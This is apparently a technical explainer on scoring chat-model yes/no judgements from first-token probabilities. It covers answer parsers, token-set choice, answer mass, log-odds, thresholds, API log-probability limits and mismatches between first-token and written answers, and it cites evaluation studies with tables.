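# Reading yes/no judgements from a chat model's first-token probabilities, and setting the decision threshold

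## Why evaluators read probabilities instead of text

A first-token readout lets an evaluator get a yes/no answer from a chat model without reading the text it writes. The evaluator asks a question and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply. This comparison needs a cut-off, and an even split often works badly because many models lean toward one answer whatever the question.

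A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, often more than a hundred thousand entries long. Given some text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token on the list. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, and a reply of 200 tokens takes roughly 200 of them.

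A model trained only to predict the next token may continue a question instead of answering it. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests and good replies, so that it answers. The tuned model receives a conversation in a fixed layout called a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each turn begins and ends. The last marker opens the model's own turn, and the next token is the first token of its reply.

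### Turning a written reply into a label

The usual way to get a yes/no label is to let the model write its reply and then use a parser, a program that searches the text for the answer. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) needed such a parser in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, where they gave three chat models the records of 1,000 real defendants from Florida and asked, "Do you think this person will commit another crime within 2 years?", with an instruction to answer yes or no.

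Some replies opened with "No." and then gave reasons, so a program need only read the first word. GPT-4o often wrote several paragraphs on the charge, the prior convictions and the difficulty of predicting anyone's behaviour, and said only at the end that, if it had to choose, its response would be "yes". The program then has to find the answer in the last paragraph and ignore any earlier "no". Other replies were refusals, such as Llama's "I cannot provide a prediction about the defendant's future behavior." The program has to recognise that these contain no label, and the evaluator has to decide what to do with the item. GPT-4o's refusals were even harder to process because they read almost exactly like its hedged answers until the closing sentence, which contained both "yes" and "no".

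Mallari and colleagues first tried a list of refusal phrases from earlier work. It flagged far too many replies, because the models would often complain about the request and then comply, a pattern known as a soft refusal. Their replacement works in four steps:

1. Reduce the reply to lower-case letters and delete phrases in which "yes" or "no" is not an answer, such as "yes or no" and "there are no".
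2. Search for phrases that announce an answer, such as "would be yes" or "leaning towards no". If one turns up, return that answer.
3. Search for phrases that signal a refusal, such as "i cannot" or "as an ai". If one turns up, return "refuse".
4. Otherwise return whichever of "yes" and "no" comes first, or "refuse" if the text contains neither.

The order of the second and third steps matters most, because a soft refusal usually contains both kinds of phrase. Mallari and colleagues checked the output by hand and found it nearly perfect, but they had tuned the rules to three models and one question. Under the procedure as they sketch it, a reply that opened with "No." and later added "I cannot be certain" would count as a refusal unless it also restated its answer in one of the listed phrases.

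A parser misses more answers when its rules fit the replies less well. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a run of earlier "yes" or "no" verdicts in a conversation shifts a model's next verdict. Twelve models judged code, forum comments and meals, producing 84,088 replies. The parser found no usable answer in 5,965 of them (7.09%). It failed on 28.4% of Qwen3 30B's replies and 22.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's, which together made up about two thirds of the failures. Both models tended to write conditional answers, such as "This depends on". The parser failed on only 4 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 8,190 replies.

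Leaving such replies out does no harm if they would have split between "yes" and "no" like the rest, but nobody knows whether they would have. Here the failure rate also differed between conditions. It was 9.71% when the model saw an item with no earlier conversation and 6.29% after a history of mostly "no" verdicts. The headline effect was −0.17 standard deviations. Temkit calculated that filling in the missing answers in the way that shrinks the effect most would bring it to −0.025, and filling them in the opposite way would bring it to −0.32. Neither extreme is likely, but the range between them is wider than the effect.

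The first version of Temkit's parser had a worse fault, a bias toward "no". It had twelve patterns for "no" and ten for "yes", and the "no" patterns were broader. The word "avoid" alone counted as a "no", while one of the matching "yes" patterns required the exact words "this is a healthy". When the parser fell back on a looser search, it also checked for "no" first, so it labelled mixed or hedged replies "no" by default. Temkit rewrote it with equally many and equally specific patterns for each answer, counted matches for both answers together, and left ties unlabelled. This moved 1,643 of the 75,898 replies collected by then from "no" to "yes". That is only about 2%, but the headline effect went from −0.14 to −0.17, and the effect in content moderation went from −0.07 to −0.12. The old parser had overcounted "no" in the baseline condition, which hid part of the difference the study was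 meant to measure.

This error is harder to notice than a missing label, because every affected reply has an ordinary "no" label. A parser can be biased toward one answer, and in the results its bias looks the same as bias in the model.

The problem extends beyond yes/no questions. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end their replies on 15 tasks with "Final answer:" and the answer. They compared pattern-matching scores with the verdicts of a language model that agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. Pattern matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 23.8 points and its ranking by 18 places. Only half a point of the lost accuracy came from replies the parser could not read. The rest came from answers it extracted but failed to match to the reference answer.

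Evaluators can reduce parsing failures by asking for a stricter format. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) ran psychological questionnaires on chat models, and its rules rejected 1.99% of replies to a naturally worded prompt and 1.17% when the prompt demanded JSON, a structured data format. Evaluators can also have a second language model extract the answer from the reply, as in the pipeline described in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), which uses a series of text patterns as the fallback. The extractors in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) were right 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the task, but errors of a few percent are as large as the fault in Temkit's first parser. This method also means paying for a second model call on every item.

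Some replies contradict themselves or never reach an answer, so no parser can extract a judgement from them. Evaluators handle these replies differently. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out of the accuracy figure, *ABCD* (2026) substitutes a random answer, and Mallari and colleagues kept "refuse" as a third label. The same set of replies can therefore produce different accuracies, depending on the convention used.

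### What the first token offers, and what it takes for granted

A first-token readout needs no parser. The evaluator runs the model once on the question and reads the probabilities for the first token, without generating any text. *HealthContradict* (2025), a medical evaluation, normalizes the probabilities of YES and NO to sum to 1 and uses the more probable answer as the label. Every item gets a label, including those on which the model would have written a long, hedged answer.

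Reading probabilities also gives evaluators a graded score. A written "yes" looks the same whether the model was close to certain or nearly undecided, and the only way to tell from text is to ask repeatedly. Temkit ran each condition ten times and took the fraction of "no" answers. Token probabilities can supply roughly the same information from a single query. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that they may approximate how often each token would appear as the answer over many identical queries. They describe what the model is likely to write, and *Express Your Doubts* (2025) warns against treating them as the model's estimate of how likely something is in the world. Sorting items into "yes" and "no" only requires a score that ranks them well.

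Reading the first-token probabilities also takes less compute, because it needs only one forward pass, while generating a reply needs one per token. The experiments of Mallari and colleagues used an average of about 5 million output tokens per model, nearly all of them in replies that the parser reduced to one word.

Companies have begun to sell this kind of output directly. Gosthipaty and Lysandre (2026), in *Decision Models in Hugging Face*, give the example of a support desk that receives a complaint about a double charge and needs to know, among other things, whether the customer wants a refund, which can be answered without prose. OpenAI says in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) that the API answers such bounded questions up to ten times faster than the same model does through the company's ordinary interface. When Willison (2026), in *Release*, submitted a picture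 and asked whether it contained any mammals, the service returned a probability of 0.0 and no text. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, compared such "decision models" with general chat models, including a Qwen model whose Yes and No probabilities they read from the first token. The two decision models with a known parent model judged an agent's actions more accurately than that parent did. OpenAI has not disclosed how it adapted its model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses a first-token readout. Either way, the user receives a number between 0 and 1 and still has to choose the threshold for "yes".

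Reading probabilities this way assumes that the first token gives the model's judgement, which is not always true. A refusal that starts "As an AI model I cannot" has "As" for its first token, which *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) counts as invalid. One of Llama's answers in the recidivism study began "Based on the information provided" and reached its "yes" only at the end. In both cases, the readout would still produce a label from whatever small probabilities "yes" and "no" had, and that label may differ from what the model goes on to write. Having a label for every item can therefore hide the items on which the model was not about to answer.

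Models that reason before they answer pose a related problem because their first token is part of the reasoning. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) inserts an empty reasoning block and reads the token after it. This yields an answer token, but the model produces it without the reasoning it was built to do.

Limited access to token probabilities is another obstacle. Mallari and colleagues used text partly because some providers don't return these probabilities, and others may return them for only the few most probable tokens.

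### Counting right and wrong labels

To see what a cut-off does, take an invented set of 200 questions. The correct answer is yes for 100 of them (the yes-items) and no for the other 100 (the no-items). Call the model's score p, the probability of "yes" when only "yes" and "no" count. It is convenient to work with the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which are 0 when p is 0.5 and rise as "yes" becomes more probable. Suppose the log-odds follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2.5 for the yes-items and on 0.5 for the no-items. Labelling an item "yes" whenever p is above 0.5 then gives these counts, rounded to whole items:

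| | Labelled "yes" | Labelled "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer yes | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Correct answer no | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. The true-positive rate is the share of yes-items that received the label "yes", here 99 out of 100, or 0.99. The true-negative rate is the share of no-items that received the label "no", here 0.31. Their average, the balanced accuracy, is 0.65. The wide gap between the two rates shows a lean toward "yes".

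Prevalence is the share of yes-items in the whole set, 50% here. It doesn't affect either rate, but it does affect plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct. With 20 yes-items and 180 no-items, accuracy for the same model and cut-off would drop from 65% to about 38%.

The threshold is the value of p, or of the log-odds, above which an item counts as "yes". Raising it moves items from the left column to the right in both rows, so the true-negative rate goes up and the true-positive rate goes down. A poor threshold can hide how well a model separates the two classes. In an example from *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026), a model looks for failures in a software agent's logs, and gives every failure a score of 0.40 and every sound log a score of 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, but the usual 0.50 catches no failures.

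The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen yes-item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen no-item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The model in Saha's example achieves 1 if "yes" means "failure". For the two bell curves above, the AUROC is about 0.92, so the invented model ranks the questions well, but the cut-off at 0.5 loses much of that benefit by calling 69 of the 100 no-items "yes".

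The natural way to find a better threshold is to test candidates on items whose correct answers are already known. If the evaluator uses the same items to choose the threshold and to measure final accuracy, the accuracy figure will be too high, because the chosen threshold will partly fit the quirks of those items. To avoid this, the evaluator can fit the threshold on held-out data, meaning labelled items kept apart from the ones behind the reported results. Held-out items used this way are called a calibration set.

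## Computing a yes/no score from the first token

The readout starts with a prompt that makes "yes" or "no" a natural first word. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* showed models short statements, asked whether they agreed, and added the instruction "Start your answer with a 'yes' or 'no'." Without that instruction, a model might start with "I agree" or its reasons. The study asked each question in a new conversation because earlier turns can change an answer.

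The software then puts the prompt into the model's chat template, including the marker that opens the model's turn. If that marker is missing, the most probable next token may be the marker itself or more of the user's message. The model then runs one forward pass, which produces a list of logits for every position in the text, and each list predicts the token that follows. The readout uses only the list at the last position of the prompt, which predicts the first token of the reply. Evaluators who run prompts of different lengths together need to check which position they read, because the software pads the shorter ones, and the last position may then be padding instead of the end of the prompt.

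Several entries on that list can mean "yes". The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, often has separate tokens for "yes" and "Yes", and for each with a space in front. The evaluator has to list the tokens that count as each answer, and these lists make up the token set. For DBRX, an open-weight model from Databricks, the commonsense researchers listed 16 yes-tokens and 30 no-tokens.

The last step turns these logits into a score. Let Y be the sum of e^logit over all the yes-tokens, and N the same sum over all the no-tokens. The yes-score is

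p = Y / (Y + N)

and its log-odds are

s = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(Y / N).

Adding up the softmax probabilities of the same tokens gives the same p, because softmax divides every term by the same total, which cancels. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used this formula to record how two models answered questions about moral dilemmas, hiring and other topics.

With one yes-token and one no-token, whose logits are a and b, the formula becomes

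p = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the logits, and s is a − b. If the yes-logit is 21.0 and the no-logit is 18.5, the difference is 2.5, e^−2.5 is about 0.082, and p is 1/1.082, or 0.92. These values are typical of a yes-item in the invented set of 200 questions. A typical no-item might have logits of 20.1 and 19.6, which give a log-odds of 0.5 and a p of 0.62. Its p is clearly lower but still above 0.5, so the usual cut-off labels the item "yes".

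### Answer mass

The yes-score ignores every token outside the token set. Answer mass measures how much that leaves out. If V is the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary, then

answer mass = (Y + N) / V.

Two items can have the same p and very different answer masses:

| | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | All other tokens | Answer mass | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
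| Item B | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.980 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The model would almost always begin its reply to item A with an answer. It would begin its reply to item B with some other word 49 times out of 50, and the score of 0.80 describes only the 1 reply in 50 that begins with an answer. Dividing by Y + N hides this difference, so the answer mass is worth saving alongside p. The DBRX code does the equivalent by storing the leftover probability as a third number called "other".

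Answer mass can be low because the model is about to refuse, or because the prompt invites a longer opening. Mills and colleagues dealt with the second problem for one of their models by starting its turn with "Answer:", a technique called prefilling. The evaluator may also have left out of the token set the form of "yes" or "no" that the model uses.

### Adding up token forms or taking the largest

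When the token set contains several forms of each answer, the formula above adds up the probabilities of each answer's forms. The alternative is to compare the largest yes-logit with the largest no-logit. The two methods usually give the same label, but they can differ. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.34, "yes" has 0.20 and "No" has 0.44. The yes-forms add up to 0.54, so the sum gives a p of 0.55 and the label "yes". The most probable single token is "No", so taking the maximum gives "no".

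Taking the maximum matches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, prove that if the top token belongs to the token set, this rule gives the same label as reading the first token of a greedy reply, except in an exact tie. Ties happen because the software often stores logits as 16-bit numbers with coarse steps. In one of their runs, the largest yes-logit and the largest no-logit were equal on 8 of 3,000 questions.

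Jayakumar and Thilak prefer the maximum for this reason, and object that a sum gives weight to forms the model never writes. Forms with tiny probabilities barely change the sum. The model would sometimes write forms with large probabilities under ordinary sampling, where the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The sum then gives the share of "yes" among sampled replies that open with an answer. Both methods fail if the token set is wrong, but with the right set, an evaluator who wants to reproduce greedy labels should take the maximum, and one who wants a graded score has good reason to add up the forms.

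### How a wrong token set produced a lean toward "yes"

Jayakumar and Thilak found such a failure in POPE, a benchmark for vision-language models, which take an image and text as input. Each question asks whether a certain object is in the image, and the correct answer is yes for exactly half the questions. The benchmark has three splits of 3,000 questions each, which differ in how the absent objects were chosen. The random split draws them at random, and the popular split uses objects that are common in the image collection. The adversarial split uses objects that often appear alongside those in the image, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

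The two wanted to test a method of their own and began by measuring the unmodified model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their score on the adversarial split was 1.2 to 8.7 points higher than the published baselines they planned to compare it with. In the evaluation code, they found a readout that compared only two tokens, 3582 for "yes" and 1217 for "no".

Both tokens exist, but the model never used them. Its prompt ended with "ASSISTANT:", so the answer came in the middle of a line, and there this tokenizer joins the preceding space to the word and treats the two as one token. Across all 9,000 questions, the first tokens under greedy decoding were these:

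| Form | Yes-token | Times produced | No-token | Times produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case, no space | 3582 | 0 | 1217 | 0 |
| Capitalised, no space | 8241 | 0 | 3782 | 0 |
| Lower case, with space | 4874 | 0 | 694 | 0 |
| Capitalised, with space | 3869 | 3,893 | 1939 | 5,107 |

Jayakumar and Thilak then scored the same model outputs with both the two-token readout and the maximum over all eight forms. POPE reports F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of "yes" labels that are correct, and recall is the true-positive rate.

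| Split | Readout | Share labelled "yes" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Two tokens | 0.760 | 0.6307 | 0.9587 | 0.7608 |
| Adversarial | Eight tokens | 0.452 | 0.8658 | 0.7827 | 0.8221 |
| Popular | Two tokens | 0.707 | 0.6797 | 0.9607 | 0.7961 |
| Popular | Eight tokens | 0.434 | 0.9140 | 0.7940 | 0.8498 |
| Random | Two tokens | 0.644 | 0.7459 | 0.9607 | 0.8397 |
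| Random | Eight tokens | 0.411 | 0.9652 | 0.7940 | 0.8713 |

On the adversarial split, the model answered "No" to 1,644 questions. The two-token readout turned 924 of those answers into "yes", including 660 that had been correct, and never turned a "Yes" into a "no". These changes lowered the true-negative rate from 0.88 to 0.44 and balanced accuracy from 0.83 to 0.70. LLaVA said "yes" slightly less than half the time, but anyone who saw only the two-token figures would conclude that it leans heavily toward "yes". That conclusion would seem plausible because some vision-language models do.

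The two-token readout can go wrong when the model's top token is neither of the two being compared, because those two can then rank in either order. Say the space-prefixed "No" has a logit of 0, the plain "yes" has −1 and the plain "no" has −2. The model writes "No", but the readout returns "yes". The comparison was still partly informative. On every split, it flipped about 81% of the yes-items that the model had wrongly answered "No". It flipped fewer of the no-items that the model had answered correctly, with 50% on the adversarial split, 41% on the popular split and 31% on the random split. The two unused logits seem to contain some of the same information, shifted toward "yes". A different threshold might have recovered part of the lost accuracy, but Jayakumar and Thilak saved only which of the two logits was larger, so this can't be checked from their records.

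They repeated the test on four more models. In the table, "copied" means the readout used LLaVA-1.5's token numbers, and "own" means it looked up the forms of "yes" and "no" in each model's own tokenizer. The last column is for searching the generated text for the first "yes" or "no". All figures are F1 on the adversarial split.

| Model | Two copied tokens | Eight copied tokens | Own tokens | Text search |
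|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.6667 | 0.0000 | 0.8521 | 0.8521 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 0.7074 | 0.8183 | 0.8183 | 0.6667 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-LLaMA2-7B | 0.7754 | 0.8001 | 0.8001 | 0.8001 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 0.6674 | 0.0000 | 0.8457 | 0.8457 |

A model that always answers "yes" on a balanced set gets an F1 of 0.6667, and one that never gives a correct "yes" gets 0. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL have different vocabularies, in which the copied token numbers stand for other pieces of text. Using two copied tokens gave "yes" for nearly everything, and using eight gave "no" for everything. A list that fixed the problem for one model therefore broke the readout for another. Tokens from each model's own tokenizer gave an F1 between 0.80 and 0.92 on every model and split. Text search failed only on InstructBLIP, where the decoded text did not begin with the answer.

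The prompt still matters when the token set is correct. On 500 adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral said "yes" 54.6% of the time with the older LLaVA template and 41.4% with its own chat template. It used the same two answer tokens in both cases and F1 barely changed (0.872 and 0.862), so here the answers themselves had changed.

The audit's main comparison used one model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits to fit on a small graphics card, and the 6.13-point gap in F1 might be different at full precision. The audit also doesn't prove any published result wrong. Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers that report LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the adversarial split. The baselines ranged from 73.54 to 82.07 for what should be the same model, and five of the six papers reported improvements smaller than 6.13 points. But none of the papers states its readout, and differences in prompt, precision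 or decoding could also explain the spread. The two-token rule is a hazard, though nobody has shown how often it has affected published numbers.

It is also easy to guard against. Jayakumar and Thilak recommend running 100 questions through each new combination of model and template, recording the most probable first token each time, and checking that the token set includes it. If the missing token is another form of "yes" or "no", it should be added to the set. Adding a word like "As" will not help, because the model isn't answering the question.

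### When the interface hides most of the probabilities

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can see every logit. Commercial interfaces return log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the softmax probabilities), usually for only the top few tokens. OpenAI's limit for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 20, and Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* gives the same maximum. If each answer has one token and both tokens are on the list, s is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

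If "yes" or "no" is missing from the list, the list still gives a bound on the score, because the missing token cannot be more probable than the last one shown. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.97, "no" is absent and the twentieth and last token has a probability of 0.00001. Then s is at least ln(0.97/0.00001), or about 11.5. The label is still "yes", but the exact score is unknown. If the evaluator uses the bound as the score, the ranking of such items will depend partly on the probability of the twentieth token.

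Liu and Zhao (2026) encountered this problem in *Memory Is a Derivation*, where they had models judge whether an AI agent's stored memories followed from its past conversations. They requested the top 100 tokens from their server. If neither answer was on the list, they recorded an error and gave the item no score. They separately counted items with only one answer on the list. Even with 100 tokens, the losing answer was missing for between 84% and 99% of the scores from Gemma, one of their models. They then recovered the exact probabilities for 120 Gemma judgements and 33 from a Qwen model, which changed none of the Gemma labels and one of the Qwen labels. A short list is therefore usually good enough for labels at the 0.5 cut-off, but much less so for comparing confident items.

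Some newer commercial models return no log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply said that the omission is deliberate and applies to all 3.X models. Access can also disappear without much warning. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user describes requests that had worked until that day but then failed with a message that the model did not support the feature.

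OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives per token. Requests for two or more alternatives from the other two caused server errors, although a later request to GPT-5.4 for 20 alternatives succeeded. The original GPT-5 models rejected such requests with the message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. A trial request to the exact model version is therefore more reliable than a general rule about the provider.

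The log-probability of the chosen token alone still bounds p. If the model wrote "yes" with a probability of 0.90, all other tokens share the remaining 0.10, so p is at least 0.90. If that probability was 0.40, p could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.

Without any log-probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate p by asking the same question repeatedly. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* asked Claude 3 and Mistral-Large each question 23 times, GPT-5 48 times and Gemini 1.0 Pro 50 times. The resulting scores are coarse. With 23 repetitions, an item whose true p is 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.10, so its estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.42 to 0.82. An item whose true p is 0.99 will give 23 identical answers about 79% of the time, which makes its estimated log-odds infinite. Repeated sampling also takes more compute than reading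 the first-token probabilities.

### Models that reason before they answer

One way to score a reasoning model is to insert the empty reasoning block from *Do Stop Me Now* and read the token probabilities right after it. In tests on two open-weight reasoning models, these probabilities were enough to sort replies into refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary answers with 99.8% accuracy, so they contain useful information about the coming reply. However, the tests do not show that a "yes" at that position agrees with the answer the model would reach after thinking, and differences should be expected on hard questions.

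Commercial interfaces may instead offer a setting that turns reasoning off. In the forum tests of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, the users set the reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI still lists that option for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model's effort settings range from "low" to "max", so an evaluator cannot turn its reasoning off this way.

The other option is to let the model finish reasoning and read the logits at the first position of its final answer. The formulas for p, s and answer mass stay the same, but the score now depends on the particular chain of reasoning. By that point the reasoning has often stated the answer, so p mostly reflects that the model is about to repeat it. A graded score then requires several runs with different reasoning. If seven runs out of ten end with a p of 0.99 and three with a p of 0.02, the average is 0.70, which estimates how often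 the model would answer "yes". Any single run would have given a score near 0 or 1. The average should be over p, not s, because log-odds give extra weight to the runs with the most extreme scores. Averaging the log-odds in this example would give a p of 0.89.

### Scores close to 0 or 1

Extreme scores are common even without reasoning. Most models in the commonsense study gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, while human answers to the same questions were much more evenly spread. In Liu and Zhao's check of Gemma, the less likely answer had a median probability of 10^−10, which corresponds to log-odds of about +23 or −23.

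At that size, p is no longer a useful way to store the score. Log-odds of 10 and 15 both become 1.0000 when p is rounded to four decimals. Even 32-bit floating-point numbers round p to exactly 1 once the log-odds pass about 17. They are much more precise near 0, so this mainly affects confident "yes" answers. Rounding gives items with different log-odds the same p, and the AUROC then counts them as ties. Liu and Zhao therefore recorded the log-odds alongside p and used the log-odds for all their thresholds. The log-odds have to be computed directly from the logits or log-probabilities, because they can't be recovered from p once it has rounded to 1.

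However, log-odds cannot produce graded scores from a model whose scores are nearly binary. Liu and Zhao judged Gemma's and Llama's scores so polarised that a fitted threshold would be fragile, and used a 0.5 cut-off for both. LLaVA-1.5 was less polarised on POPE. The average gap between its largest yes-logit and largest no-logit was 2.07 for correct "yes" answers and 1.48 for correct "no" answers, against 0.70 for wrong "yes" answers and 0.96 for wrong "no" answers. With gaps that small, p would have preserved the ranking as well as log-odds.

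Small differences in log-odds can also be unreliable. Liu and Zhao ran every scoring job twice with identical inputs. The median difference between runs was about 10^−8 for Gemma and Llama, but 0.2 to 0.5 for the Qwen model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Differences that large can change the label of an item near the threshold from one run to the next.

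## When the first token and the written answer disagree

A first-token readout can give a misleading label in two ways. The model may have been about to open with another word, such as "As" or "Based", but comparing "yes" with "no" still produces a label. Or the model may open with one answer and then reason its way to the other. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) calls the first failure misalignment and the second misinterpretation. Misinterpretation also includes replies such as "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article. A yes/no reply that began "No doubt" would be misread in the same way.

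An evaluator can detect a forced choice with one forward pass by checking whether the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is something other than an answer token. The compliance rate is the share of items on which the most probable token is an answer token. A contradicted opening looks normal at the first token, so the evaluator has to generate the reply to find it.

Compliance and answer mass can differ because compliance is based on the greedy reply, while answer mass is the probability that a sampled reply starts with "Yes" or "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "No" has 0.25 and "The" has 0.45, the answer mass is 0.55, but the item is non-compliant because the greedy reply starts with "The".

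### Two studies of multiple-choice questions

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the first-token answer and the written answer differ. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 survey questions about public issues and on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest probability. For the written answer, they let the model reply in full and used a trained classifier to identify which option it had chosen. The classifier agreed with human labels on 99% of the survey replies.

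On the survey questions, the mismatch rate in the Llama 2 family fell from 66.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters (7B) to 13.3% for the 70B model. Refusals explained much of this, since the 7B model refused up to 51.4% of the questions, but many mismatches did not involve a refusal. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced but did not eliminate the mismatch for five of the six. Showing them a sample reply often made it worse. The sample ended in "Answer: C", and Llama 2 70B's first-token readout then gave C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strict instruction. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

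The results on MMLU show how far the two kinds of answer can differ without much effect on accuracy:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
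| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

Llama 2 70B's first token and written answer differed on 13.2% of the questions, but accuracy differed by only 1.7 points between the two readouts. On some of the mismatched questions both answers were wrong, and on others the questions that only the first token got right offset those that only the written answer got right. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the readouts agree.

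The follow-up, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested whether the answers survive changes to the format of the question. It covered four models, with mismatch rates from 10.2% for Mistral 7B to 56.8% for Gemma 7B. The researchers added typos, swapped words, reordered the options and added new ones. They measured consistency by entropy, which is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers vary. When they reordered the options, the results were:

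| Model | Mismatch rate | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were more consistent than first-token answers for every model except Mistral, whose written answers usually began with the option letter. Part of this advantage comes from refusals, because a model that refuses a question in every format counts as perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios, so it showed no bias toward any option there. But Gemma rarely answered outside the listed options, and its written answers were still much more stable.

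Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", and Llama 2 began with a space token, so the answer letter was not the first token. Wang and colleagues tried reading Gemma's third token and Llama 2's second instead. This made the first-token answers slightly more robust, but the written answers were still better.

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and choosing among four letters is a different task from saying yes or no. Replies to yes/no questions can be much more regular. In Braun's study of response bias in such questions, 99.4% of the replies were a bare "yes" or "no".

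### What a forced choice measures

An evaluator cannot learn from a mismatch rate what the forced choice depends on. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) investigated this in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, using chat models as judges that read two responses to the same instruction and pick the better one. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order. A judge that picks the first position both times has picked a different response each time. Such a reversal is called a flip, and the flip rate measures position bias.

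The judges were three sizes of Qwen3, with reasoning mode turned off, along with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The pairs came from JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs on mostly technical questions, and LLMBar, which has 419 pairs on short instructions. The judges were prompted for exactly one character. The first-token readout chose the verdict with the larger logit. For comparison, each judge also wrote up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 on a second attempt, and a parser searched the text for phrases that announced a verdict.

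A pair counted as compliant if the judge's most probable first token was a verdict in both orders. The last column below gives the flip rate when the judge wrote a reply only if its most probable first token was not a verdict.

| Judge | Benchmark | Labels | Compliant pairs | Flip rate, first token | Flip rate, replies where needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 100% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
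| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 97.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

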